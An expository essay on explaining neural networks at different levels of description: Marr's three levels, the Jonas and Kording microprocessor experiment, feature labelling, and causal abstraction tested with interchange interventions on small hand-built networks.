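# Describing what a neural network computes: algorithms and unit-level detail as different levels of explanation

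## Three levels of description, and what pseudocode adds

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of multiplications and additions, with a simple non-linear step in between. One way to explain a trained network is to list what its parts do, for example that one unit responds to French text and one connection suppresses a certain word. Another is to state the procedure the network carries out, as a programmer would in pseudocode, the half-formal English used to show how a program works. The list and the procedure answer different questions, and much research on the insides of language models is an attempt to work out the procedure from the list.

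### Units, weights and transformers

The basic element of a network is the unit, or neuron. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant *b* (the bias), and applies a fixed function *f* to the total, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. For inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the unit's activation is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). The weights are fixed after training, while the activations depend on the input. Units sit in layers, each layer feeds the next, and one run from input to output is called a forward pass.

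Training sets a network's weights by comparing its output with the desired output on many examples and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The examples specify the inputs and the desired outputs, but not the values of the hidden units in between. Smolensky pointed out in *Proper treatment of connectionism* that training therefore leaves open what the hidden units will compute. A trained network needs explaining because nobody wrote down the method it uses.

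The language models behind today's chatbots are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token's position. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a weight for every earlier position and takes a weighted average of information from those positions. A small network of ordinary units then processes each position separately. The attention heads and the small network both add their results to the existing vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

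The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as studying a neural network's inner computations and "translating them into human-understandable algorithms". It repeats a popular comparison with reverse-engineering a compiled program, where the engineer has the machine code but none of the names and comments that made the source code readable. The field's usual building blocks are features and circuits. A feature is an interpretable property that the activations encode, such as the presence of a curve in an image. Researchers usually look for features in combinations of units, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that is enough to produce one behaviour.

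Features and circuits are parts, though, and the definition requires algorithms. Relating parts to algorithms is an old problem in the study of brains.

### Marr's three levels

In the mid-1970s David Marr, who worked on vision at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, complained that physiologists had learned much about single neurons but very little about what circuits of neurons were for. *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (Marr and Poggio, 1976) proposed four nearly independent levels of description: the nature of the computation, the algorithms that carry it out, the commitment of an algorithm to particular mechanisms, and the hardware. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), a working paper from the same year, uses the example of the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. The mathematics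 defines the result but leaves the method open. An engineer with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers would use the fast Fourier transform, a serial algorithm, while one with a laser and photographic plates would use a parallel, optical algorithm. In this scheme, adders and memories belong to the level of mechanisms, and transistors and neurons to the level of hardware.

The famous version has three levels. Marr (1982) defended it in *Vision* by arguing that studying only neurons will not explain perception. He compared this to trying to explain bird flight by studying only feathers, when understanding what feathers are for requires aerodynamics.

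The book's worked example is a supermarket cash register, which Marr (1982) described at three levels. The computational level covers what the register does and why. The register adds prices rather than multiplying them because addition fits what shoppers expect: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not change the bill, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr's claim that these rules define addition uniquely is not strictly true, because addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2, also obeys them. But his general approach of deriving the function from the task, without referring to any part of the machine, still works.

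The algorithmic level, which Marr called "representation and algorithm", covers how the register adds. This requires first choosing a notation for numbers, then a procedure for adding them. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals, and each notation makes some facts easy to see and others hard. Decimal makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten, and binary whether it is a power of two. The procedure depends heavily on the notation. In decimal, the register can add the rightmost digits, carry if the sum exceeds 9, and move left, but this procedure would be of little use for Roman numerals.

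The implementational level describes what physically carries out the steps. Marr pointed out that the register's transistors and a child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm. He also gave the example of a machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set. It plays tic-tac-toe using a standard algorithm that cannot lose.

The levels constrain each other only loosely, so a finding at one may not affect another. For example, Marr and Poggio published a stereo vision algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes, but experiments on human perception then persuaded them that the brain does not use it. Their second algorithm fared better, while the theory of what stereo vision has to compute stayed the same. Behaviour could distinguish the two algorithms because, as Marr noted, different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when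 they run short of information or reach the limits of their performance.

Many later authors have kept the "what" of the computational level and dropped the "why". Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, argue for restoring the "why", using the example of a brainstem circuit that controls eye movements. The circuit receives signals for eye velocity and integrates them to produce signals for eye position. It performs integration rather than, say, factorization because the position of a real eye is the integral of its velocity. Studying the neurons alone would not reveal that reason, which lies in the eye and its movement.

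### Levels of analysis and levels of composition

Bechtel and Shagrir stress that Marr's levels are levels of analysis, meaning three kinds of question that one can ask about the same object, whatever its size. These levels are easily confused with levels of composition, on which a whole ranks above its parts, as a body ranks above its organs and an organ above its cells.

A single neuron can be described at all three levels. Suppose a unit takes two numbers and outputs the amount by which the first exceeds the second, or zero if it does not. Its computational description is that it measures an excess, which later layers need. Its algorithmic description is "subtract, then replace a negative result with zero". Its implementational description covers the stored weights and the arithmetic on the chip. A table of all the weights in a hundred-billion-weight model is still only an implementational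 description, because the level of analysis does not depend on the size of the object described.

Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, show the same freedom in a real system, the deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari games from the screen image. They place its visual front end at the implementational level of the whole system, then analyze the front end separately at the computational, algorithmic and implementational levels.

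McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, goes further and argues that Marr's scheme conflates two changes in description. One is a change of grain, from large components to small ones. The other is a change of context, from what a part is in itself to what it does for the system around it. A processor instruction that stores the contents of one register at a certain memory address can mean "set the carry digit" at one place in a program and "add the new letter to the current line" at another. The grain is the same, but the role differs. McClamrock also sees no reason why a system should have exactly one algorithmic level. A program in Lisp, a high-level programming language, may call for the first item on a list without specifying how the machine stores lists or finds their first items. Another program below it may find the item, using its own steps and primitives, and the transistors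 may be many layers further down. The number of such algorithmic levels has to be discovered for each system, and it could be zero.

### What an algorithm fixes

Two people can agree on what a machine computes and still disagree about its algorithm. For example, selection sort and merge sort both turn the list 5, 2, 8, 1 into 1, 2, 5, 8. Selection sort finds the smallest item, sets it aside as the start of the answer, and repeats the search on what is left. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items.

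Selection sort and merge sort produce the same list through different intermediate steps. Halfway through, selection sort holds 1, 2, the correct beginning of the answer. Just before its final merge, merge sort holds the two ordered halves 2, 5 and 1, 8, and has not yet determined that 1 is the smallest item. On a thousand items, selection sort makes 499,500 comparisons, while merge sort makes fewer than 10,000. Unlike the function "return the list in order", an algorithm specifies the intermediate quantities and the order in which they appear, and these determine its running time and how it goes wrong when something interrupts it.

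An algorithm also leaves much of its implementation open. Selection sort can run on an array in memory, a chain of linked records or playing cards on a table, and it is the same algorithm in each case. Love (2015), in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, illustrates the three levels with a digital computer, where the hardware is the implementational level, the program is the algorithmic level and the program's specification is the computational level. Love adds that any number of programs can meet one specification, so matching the behaviour is never enough to single one out, which is a standing complaint against theories at the algorithmic level. He also doubts that the three levels can be separated so neatly in a brain.

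### The dispute of 1985

Researchers disagreed early on about where neural networks belong in this scheme. David Rumelhart and James McClelland had proposed a model of human memory in which each memory is a pattern spread across many units, and no single unit stands for any one item. Its rivals included John Morton's logogen model, in which each word has its own detector. Donald Broadbent objected in *A Question of Levels* (1985). By his opponents' account, he granted that memory is probably distributed in this way but placed the claim at the implementational level. On this account, he thought that psychology should concern itself with the computational level, and that psychological evidence was therefore irrelevant to the claim.

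In *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, Rumelhart and McClelland (1985) answered that Broadbent had skipped Marr's level of representation and algorithm. Their model belonged at that level because it specified how memory represents information and the steps by which it stores and retrieves it. Morton's model did the same, so the two were competitors, even if a distributed system can compute only what a localized one can. Two sorting algorithms can produce the same output but differ enormously in how their running time grows with the length of the list, and running time is the kind of thing psychologists measure.

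A subtler objection compares the logogen model to a program in Pascal, a high-level language, and the network to the assembly code that a compiler makes from that program. Assembly code lists the processor's own instructions one by one. Pascal is shorter and clearer, so the objection sees no reason to work in assembly. Rumelhart and McClelland thought the analogy very misleading. Pascal and assembly match exactly only when a compiler produced the assembly from the Pascal. Compilers can produce only a small fraction of all possible assembly programs, and a program written directly in assembly may have no equivalent in Pascal.

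Rumelhart and McClelland preferred a comparison with physics, which Smolensky had suggested to them. Newtonian mechanics gives nearly the same predictions as quantum theory over a wide range and is much easier to use, and physicists know where it breaks down. Logogens might likewise be convenient approximations to something finer. A theorist who works with logogens has to decide whether a word has one of them or three. In a distributed model, the nearest thing to a logogen is a pattern that emerges from many interacting units, so the number need not be whole. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that the algorithmic level probably has many sublevels.

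McClamrock tells the story a little differently, with Broadbent claiming the algorithmic level for the standard psychological models. He saw no point in arguing over which models were really algorithmic, and that seems right. If a system can have several algorithmic levels, a network model and a coarser model can both describe procedures, and the remaining question is whether each is accurate. But the remark about compilers is still apt, because training, unlike compiling, starts from examples and produces weights without passing through a source program. There is therefore no guarantee that a trained network has a short, exact higher-level description.

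### A forward pass as pseudocode

Rumelhart and McClelland's answer has a consequence that is easy to miss. If a network model already describes a procedure, then every trained network comes with an algorithm for free. The forward pass is a finite series of definite steps, and anyone with the weights can write it out. Take a network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, neither of them negative, and two hidden units:

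```
h1 = max(0, 1*a - 1*b)
h2 = max(0, 0*a + 1*b)
y  = 1*h1 + 1*h2
```

This is correct pseudocode and complete to the last weight. It is also just a list of units with equals signs in it. A reader has to try some numbers (7 and 4 give 3, then 4, then 7) before noticing that the output is always the larger of the two inputs. Here is another account of the same network:

```
excess = how far a exceeds b, or 0 if it does not
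return b + excess
```

The steps are the same, but the variables now have a meaning in terms of the task. The particular weights are gone, and with them the claim that they matter. A network that doubled the weights into the first hidden unit and halved the weight out of it would fit the description equally well. A third version goes further:

```
if a > b, return a
otherwise, return b
```

The third text names a yes-or-no quantity, "*a* is greater than *b*", that no unit holds as such. To connect it with the network, someone has to stipulate that any positive value of h1 counts as "yes" and zero counts as "no". The text also omits the size of h1, which the network needs because it rebuilds *a* from *b* and the difference instead of selecting *a* from the two candidates. The format can't settle whether the third text describes this network's algorithm or only its function, written as an algorithm.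 All three texts are pseudocode, and the variables they name and the details they leave out determine their level of description.

The same holds for full-size transformers, where transcribing the network directly gives an algorithm that is either too general or too long. The general version is a loop of perhaps a dozen lines that, for each layer, adds the output of the attention heads to the vectors and then adds the output of the ordinary units. It fits every transformer of that design, whether the model translates Finnish or plays chess, because everything particular to the model is in the weights that the loop reads in. The long version writes out the weights, which makes it specific to one model but far too long to be useful. Even a cleverer conversion can be enormous, like the program of 16 million lines that researchers extracted automatically from a trained transformer.

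Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, make the point in Marr's terms. They write that, without some further interpretation, his levels apply to a trained network only trivially, with the vectors as the representations and the forward pass as the algorithm. They want interpretation to identify what the vectors stand for and what implicit procedure the forward pass carries out.

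A programmer can write any assembly program in Pascal by giving each machine register a variable and copying the instructions one at a time. But there may be no Pascal version with fewer variables, each of which means something.

From here on, a unit-level description means an account of individual units, weights or labelled features, in whatever notation. An algorithmic description means an account of the steps that lead from input to output and the variables those steps use. An algorithmic description has to omit some of what the system does, and it can be wrong because of what it omits. McClamrock gives the example of an adding machine that overflows. If it fails only on astronomically large sums, "it adds" is a fine idealization, but if it fails on every sum above 7, "it adds" is a bad description. He knew of no general rule for how closely a description must match the system, but he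 named two dangers. A high-level account may stray too far from what the system does, and a low-level account may bury the important processes in irrelevant detail. These dangers still frame the debate over what makes such an explanation satisfying.

### Where the parts of a network go

Researchers who apply Marr's levels to machine learning disagree about which parts of a system belong to which level. Hamrick and Mohamed treat the deep Q-network as a learning system. Its computational level is the goal of earning as much reward as possible, its algorithmic level is the learning rule (Q-learning), and its implementation level includes the architecture of the neural network. For the visual front end, they instead place the convolutional architecture at the algorithmic level, and implementation concerns whether it runs on one graphics chip or several. They expected some readers to disagree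 with these assignments and welcomed it, because arguing about levels exposes hidden assumptions. They also considered splitting the algorithmic level in two, as in the 1976 scheme.

Davies and Khakzar do object, but more to what is being analyzed than to how the analysis is divided into levels. They argue that analyzing the learning rule is useful for designing a system but has no bearing on what the trained network represents or which procedure it has learned. Two networks trained with the same algorithm can run quite different algorithms. They propose dividing research on trained networks into semantic interpretation (what the internal states represent) and algorithmic interpretation (what operations the network performs on them). The search for circuits falls under algorithmic interpretation.

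*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) puts circuits a level lower, at implementation, along with neurons and attention heads. By that classification, most interpretability research so far has been about implementation, with some work beginning on algorithms and very little on the computational level. The two views may be closer than they seem. A diagram of which heads feed which others describes wiring, and it becomes part of an algorithm when someone can say what each connection carries and what each head does with it. The 1976 scheme had a level for this in-between case, the level of adders and memories between the algorithm and the transistors, but the three-level version dropped it.

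He and colleagues suggest that each study should state the level of its main claim. Their example is a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. A computational claim is that the model completes such sentences correctly. An algorithmic claim is that it first locates the subject, then determines whether it is singular or plural, then chooses the matching verb form. An implementational claim is that a certain set of neurons encodes the number of the subject. A model could easily have such neurons but choose its verbs in some other way, so finding them does not show which procedure the model uses.

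## A chip with every transistor visible: why complete detail does not give the algorithm

Neurons that encode whether a subject is singular or plural are only a small part of a model. A complete description would include every connection and every state. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether that much detail would reveal the procedure, using a simulated computer chip whose procedure is in the textbooks. They studied the chip with the standard methods of neuroscience, as if it were a brain.

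### The chip and its games

The chip was the MOS 6502, a processor from 1975 that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. A team called Visual6502 had removed the casing of several chips with hot acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the wiring of 3,510 transistors, which act as switches. The resulting simulator gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall and treated the three games as the chip's behaviours. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games and had no joystick, so the chip only started each one up.

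Engineers already know what a satisfying account of a processor looks like. The 6502 processor repeats a short cycle: it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out by changing a register (a store for one byte) or by reading or writing memory. If the instruction is an addition, the decoder switches on the arithmetic unit. That unit contains one-bit adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. A one-bit adder takes two bits and a carry from the column to the right. Its sum bit is 1 if an odd number of these three inputs are 1, and its outgoing carry is 1 if at least two are.

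Jonas and Kording wanted an account with these layers that explains how each module's outputs depend on its inputs. They also mention the biologist Yuri Lazebnik's practical standard that understanding a system means being able to fix it when it breaks. For a single part, the equivalent is a description accurate enough to build a working replacement.

### What each method returned

The first analysis used an algorithm to group the transistors around three of the chip's registers by how they were wired together. It found transistors that hold a state between clock ticks, others that mostly invert a signal, and others that connect the registers to a shared data line. These groups are real, but they do not explain how the chip carries out an instruction.

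Next, Jonas and Kording damaged the transistors one at a time, by forcing each one on, and checked whether the game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of the damage | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games start | 1,565 |
| No game starts | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.) A neuroscientist who found 186 such parts in a brain might describe some of them as specific to Donkey Kong. But the transistors carry out small functions like addition, and none of them is specific to a game. If the damage spoils the carry from one column of the adder, a game that needs that carry while starting up will crash, and a game that doesn't will run normally. The difference between the games comes from which numbers they add.

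Neuroscientists also describe a neuron by its tuning curve, which shows how its firing rate varies with some property of a stimulus. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the pixel the game had just drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they show has a direct role in setting it. They suspect the tuning reflects different stages of the game.

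Correlations between transistors were no more helpful. In a sample of 64, most pairs had almost no correlation, yet a model that assumed the transistors switched independently was badly wrong about how often many of them switched together. Recordings from brains show the same pattern. The adder shows one way this can happen. If its three input bits are random, the sum bit has no correlation with any one of them, although the three together determine it completely.

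Brain scans and some electrodes measure the average activity of many neurons, so Jonas and Kording also averaged transistor switching over regions of the chip. They found rhythms specific to each region and a spread of frequencies much like a brain's. In the chip, these patterns are by-products of the computation and carry little information about how it works.

They then applied Granger causality to the averaged signals, which counts a signal X as influencing Y if X's past improves a prediction of Y that already uses Y's own past. The method correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. It also wrongly indicated influence between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Without the circuit diagram, nobody could have separated the true findings from the false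 ones.

The last method, non-negative matrix factorization, used all 3,510 transistors at once. It approximated each transistor's activity as a weighted sum of a few shared time courses. Jonas and Kording used six time courses, choosing that number by hand because it gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals of known purpose. Some followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The chip depends on both signals, but knowing about them does not explain what it does with the data it reads.

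So several of the findings were true, but they were about parts and signals. The textbook account describes quantities like "the contents of register A", which many transistors hold jointly, and steps like "decode the instruction". None of the methods was designed to look for a hierarchy of such quantities. The choice of games added to the problem, because starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once, and damaging one transistor could not isolate any of them.

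### Objections to the experiment

When Jonas presented the work at an MIT workshop, some listeners accused him of attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison provocative but misleading. Brains vary in their responses, have backup circuits and rewire themselves as they learn. A processor's software is also separate from its hardware, whereas in a brain, Sejnowski said, the software is the hardware.

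Jonas and Kording warn against generalizing from processors to brains. But many of the differences make the chip easier to analyze, since it is deterministic and has only one type of transistor. Backup circuits in a brain would make it harder to learn anything from damaging one part at a time. A more serious difference is that the chip runs separate software. Its cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions is the same for every game, and the rules of Donkey Kong are in the program, so even a perfect account of the chip would leave the game unexplained. A trained network has no separate program, so an account of it has to cover both the general mechanism and the rules specific to the task.

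In another respect, trained networks are much closer to the chip than to a brain. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that researchers can observe and change anything inside an artificial network, as far as their computing power allows. Many authors have argued that even such access to a brain would leave most of the work of explanation undone.

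Another complaint is that the experiment applied its methods without a hypothesis. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) argue that researchers should usually break a behaviour down into component processes before looking for them in the tissue. One can understand chess without knowing what the pieces are made of. They cite the chip study as support, and Jonas and Kording largely agree, writing that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. The complaint is fair, and it supports the conclusion that complete data does not supply the hypothesis. The difficulty is greater with a trained network, because no engineer designed the procedure and no textbook describes it.

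Jonas and Kording concede that they would have learned more from damaging transistors if they had controlled the code the chip ran, for instance by making it repeat one arithmetic operation. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests that studying the chip module by module could eventually produce an account that would satisfy an engineer, but notes that nobody knows what the brain's modules are.

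In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) include the 6502 in a benchmark of simulated systems. They pair the simulated transistors with two higher-level descriptions of the chip, one of its gates and one of its instructions, and write out by hand how the levels correspond. A researcher can then change a value in a description, make the matching change in the transistors, and see whether the results agree. They tested more than thirty measures of whether such a description is valid. Across the benchmark, only measures based on interventions reliably separated correct descriptions from deliberately faulty ones, and the best often needed only about 30 interventions. Good interventions can check a description of a complex system, but as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge, someone must first supply the description and the correspondence.

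Automated methods can recover more of the low-level detail. *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022) uses the same simulator to train a model that infers which transistors influence which others. Even a perfect result would be a wiring diagram with arrows showing influence, and the researchers in the chip study already knew the wiring.

### Labelled neurons and features

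Much work on language models produces labels for units and features. The survey *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that reads the word "dog" and encodes the features "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Such labels describe what the network represents, but not how it uses those representations.

Neuroscientists know the problem from the grandmother cell, a hypothetical neuron that responds only to something as specific as the sight of one's grandmother. *Genealogy of the "grandmother cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the name to a parable that Jerry Lettvin told in 1967. Marr argued in *Vision* that finding such a cell would show that it exists, but not why it does, or how the brain could build it from the outputs of other cells. The discovery would also not show what the rest of the brain does when the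 cell fires.

Researchers now often look for features with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that represent a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. They then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. SAEBench, a benchmark that Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025, scores these tools on how cleanly they separate features and how accurately they reconstruct the original activity. Méloux and colleagues object that a method can have such desirable properties and still get the causal structure wrong.

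In one of their test cases, a system takes a number *x* and computes m = 2x + 1 and, separately, y = 3x + 2. If *x* is 4, then *m* is 9 and *y* is 14. The system does compute *m*, so a label for it would be correct. Because *y* always equals 1.5m + 0.5, the theory that the system computes *y* from *m* also fits every observation. But if someone sets *m* to 3, the theory predicts that *y* will fall to 5, and *y* stays at 14.

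Even a feature that the system uses may be consistent with several algorithms. When sorting 5, 2, 8, 1, selection sort establishes on its first pass that 1 is the smallest item, and merge sort establishes this at the start of its final merge. Finding a feature for "1 is the smallest" would not distinguish the two algorithms unless we also knew which steps produced it and which steps use it next. Labels are still valuable because they suggest quantities that the algorithm might contain. Jonas and Kording's methods failed to suggest such quantities for the chip.

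### Whether trained networks have short descriptions

The 6502 has a compact description because people designed it around one. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that a network trained on a complex task has such a description. A few screens of code that students can understand are enough to define and train a network that recognizes objects. But the trained network contains millions of weights, and nobody can explain how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to those weights.

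Their argument is about compression. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. For Go, they estimate that there are about 10^1600 reasonably probable games alone, and nobody knows a short way to judge a position. They conjecture that the rules of good play are "heavy tailed", meaning that after any small set of rules, the remaining ones still contain a lot of useful information. This would explain why centuries of instructional books have not fully described how to play well.

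Object recognition has the same difficulty, in their view, because the world is full of arbitrary facts. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and a famous song features red ones. These facts don't follow from any principle, so a system that knows them has to store them. At the time, researchers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not interpret even the shrunken networks.

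Lillicrap and Kording also reject the analogy with physics, where temperature and pressure summarize the behaviour of many atoms. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each neuron may be unique and shaped by a lifetime's experience. They conclude that, at least for now, understanding must come from what people can write down compactly, namely the architecture, the objective that training optimizes, and the learning rule. Engineers can also use these to build new systems, which they cannot do with a finished set of weights. Lillicrap and Kording recommend that neuroscientists ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

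The size of a game is weak evidence that it has no short winning strategy, though. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. The number of possible games grows without limit as the heaps get larger, but the winning strategy is short. The player writes the heap sizes in binary and leaves an even number of 1s in every column. The case for Go therefore depends on the failure to find such a rule, not on the number of possible games.

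The argument from balloons also fails to separate stored facts from the procedure that uses them. An encyclopedia is hard to compress, but the method for looking something up in it is short. A network could likewise hold a vast number of irreducible facts and still retrieve and combine them by a procedure that can be described briefly. Lillicrap and Kording do separate principles from data, but they look for the principles in training and treat what the network has learned as data. The trained network might also contain some of the principles.

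Knowing how a network was trained also does not settle which procedure it learned, as Davies and Khakzar pointed out. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes artificial networks whose connections, learning rule and entire training history are known, yet leaves open what it means to understand them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) starts from the same point as Lillicrap and Kording but treats the mechanisms that training produces as something to investigate.

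Lillicrap and Kording say it would count against their view if people had an intermediate language in which they could write a powerful network for Go or image recognition without training it. A less demanding test would be to replace a network with increasingly long descriptions and measure how much of its performance each one recovers. If a few rules recovered nearly all of it, the network would have a short description, but if every further rule kept adding a little more, the heavy-tailed picture would be right.

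So far the evidence is mixed. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses grokking, in which a network that seems only to have memorized its training examples suddenly starts to succeed on new ones. When this happens, the network's estimated description length typically falls. Researchers have also found short programs in some small networks. But language models appear to do arithmetic with many partial rules at once, much as one would expect from a heavy tail. For Go, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that studying a network's mechanisms can bring out knowledge the network acquired on its own. That would put some of its skill into words, but a few new insights would not amount to a short description of everything it does.

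Failing to find a short description is weaker evidence than any of this. The 6502 has a short description, and Jonas and Kording's methods did not find it even though every transistor was visible.

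## A network that compares pairs: what it means for a network to run an algorithm

Méloux and colleagues used matched interventions to check descriptions of the 6502 chip. Such interventions also define exactly what it means for a network to run a certain algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard explain this definition with a task from psychology.

### The task and a three-step algorithm

The task presents two pairs of objects and asks whether the same relation, "same" or "different", holds in both. The answer is yes for two squares and two smiling faces, because both pairs match. It is also yes for a square with a diamond and a smile with a frown, because both pairs differ. It is no for a square with a diamond and two smiling faces. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, while pigeons and other primates have not shown that they can. Two-year-olds manage it only with explicit symbols. Trained neural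 networks solve the task for objects they have never seen, although some psychologists had argued that it requires a symbolic architecture and that neural networks would not generalize correctly. The question now is whether the networks have learned the algorithm those psychologists had in mind.

That algorithm has three steps. If the objects are A1 to A4, each coded as 0 or 1, it goes:

```
B1 = 1 if A1 equals A2, otherwise 0
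B2 = 1 if A3 equals A4, otherwise 0
C  = 1 if B1 equals B2, otherwise 0      (1 means "yes")

A1    A2      A3    A4
  \  /          \  /
   B1            B2
     \          /
      \        /
          C
```

A program that looked up the answer in a table of all sixteen inputs would behave identically without ever working out B1 or B2.

The diagram is a causal model, which consists of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each variable that computes its value from the variables with arrows leading into it. An intervention overrides a mechanism and holds the variable at a chosen value. For example, on the input 1, 1, 0, 0, B1, B2 and C are all 1. If we hold B2 at 0, C becomes 0, although A3 and A4 are still equal. A neural network is also a causal model, with units as its variables and weighted sums as its mechanisms.

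An alignment map connects the two models. For each variable of the algorithm, it picks out a group of units and gives a rule that turns their activations into a value of that variable. The groups may not overlap, and some units may belong to no group. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if the following holds for every intervention *i* that the map covers:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

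Here L is the low-level model (the network), H is the high-level model (the algorithm), and L_i is the network with the change *i* made to it. Run computes the values of all the variables. τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and ω translates a change to the network into a change to the algorithm. Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same values as translating the change, making it in the algorithm and running that. The lookup table would fail this test because it contains nothing one could change to make it treat the first pair as different.

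### A network built by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small network that passes. It has four inputs, two layers of four hidden units and one output:

```
h1 = max(0, x1 - x2)        h2 = max(0, x2 - x1)
h3 = max(0, x3 - x4)        h4 = max(0, x4 - x3)

g1 = max(0, h1 + h2 - h3 - h4)
g2 = max(0, h3 + h4 - h1 - h2)
g3 = max(0, h1 + h2)
g4 = max(0, h3 + h4)

y  = max(0, g1 + g2 - 0.99*g3 - 0.99*g4)
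```

The answer is yes if *y* is 0 and no if *y* is positive. The sum h1 + h2 is the gap between the first two inputs, and h3 + h4 is the gap between the last two. The output is positive only when one gap is zero or very close to zero and the other is not.

| | Both pairs different | First pair same, second different |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| h1 to h4 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
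| g1 to g4 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Sum before the last max | −1.98 | 0.01 |
| y | 0 | 0.01 |
| Answer | yes | no |

The minus signs in front of 0.99 are essential because with plus signs, the first input would give 1.98 and the wrong answer. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a larger version of the network whose output formula has the same negative terms. In that version each shape is a pair of arbitrary decimals, so the shapes in both pairs can differ, but by unequal amounts. The subtraction keeps the network from treating such a case as one match and one mismatch, unless one gap is more than 199 times the other. On inputs of 0 and 1, g1 and g2 would be enough by themselves.

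The alignment map assigns B1 to the units h1 and h2. B1 is 1 if their activations are equal and 0 if not. It assigns B2 to h3 and h4 under the same rule, and C is 1 if *y* is zero or less. The units g1 to g4 correspond to nothing in the algorithm.

We can test the map with an interchange intervention, which runs the network on one input, the base, while setting some of its units to the values they have on another input, the source. In this example, the base is 1, 0, 0, 1, where both pairs differ, and the source is 0, 0, 1, 1, where both match. The correct answer to each is yes. If we take B1 from the source, then in the algorithm B1 becomes 1 while B2 stays at 0, so C is 0 and the answer changes to no. In the network, h1 and h2 take their source values, both 0, while h3 and h4 keep their base values, 0 and 1. The second layer is then 0, 1, 0, 1, and *y* is 0.01, which also means no. Neither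 input gives this answer by itself, so the agreement is evidence about the intermediate step as well as about behaviour.

Every other swap on this network also works, because the second layer uses h1 and h2 only through their sum, which is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a differing pair, and treats h3 and h4 the same way. For the larger network, which has three shapes and therefore 81 inputs, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues provide code that confirms the match. Swapping both variables at once, each from its own source, allows 531,441 combinations alone.

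The map covers only activations that some input produces, and the algorithm can fail to describe the network in other states. For example, no input makes h1 and h2 both positive. If an experimenter forced both to 5, the rule "equal activations mean same" would give B1 the value 1, but the later units would respond as if to a gap of 10.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that any alignment map combines three kinds of simplification. The first drops variables, as this map drops g1 to g4. The second merges several variables into one, as this map merges h1 and h2 into B1. The third merges values, as this map counts the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) both as "different", so the description no longer shows which of the two objects had the larger number.

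The test also shows that "if *a* > *b*, return *a*, otherwise return *b*" gives the right function but the wrong algorithm for the two-unit network that returned the larger of two numbers, if any positive h1 counts as "*a* is greater". With 7, 4 as the base and 5, 3 as the source, h1 from the source is 2, which counts as "yes". With that "yes" swapped into the base, the description gives the base's *a*, which is 7. With the 2 swapped in, the network adds it to 4 and returns 6. The other description, "return *b* plus the excess", also gives 6 and passes.

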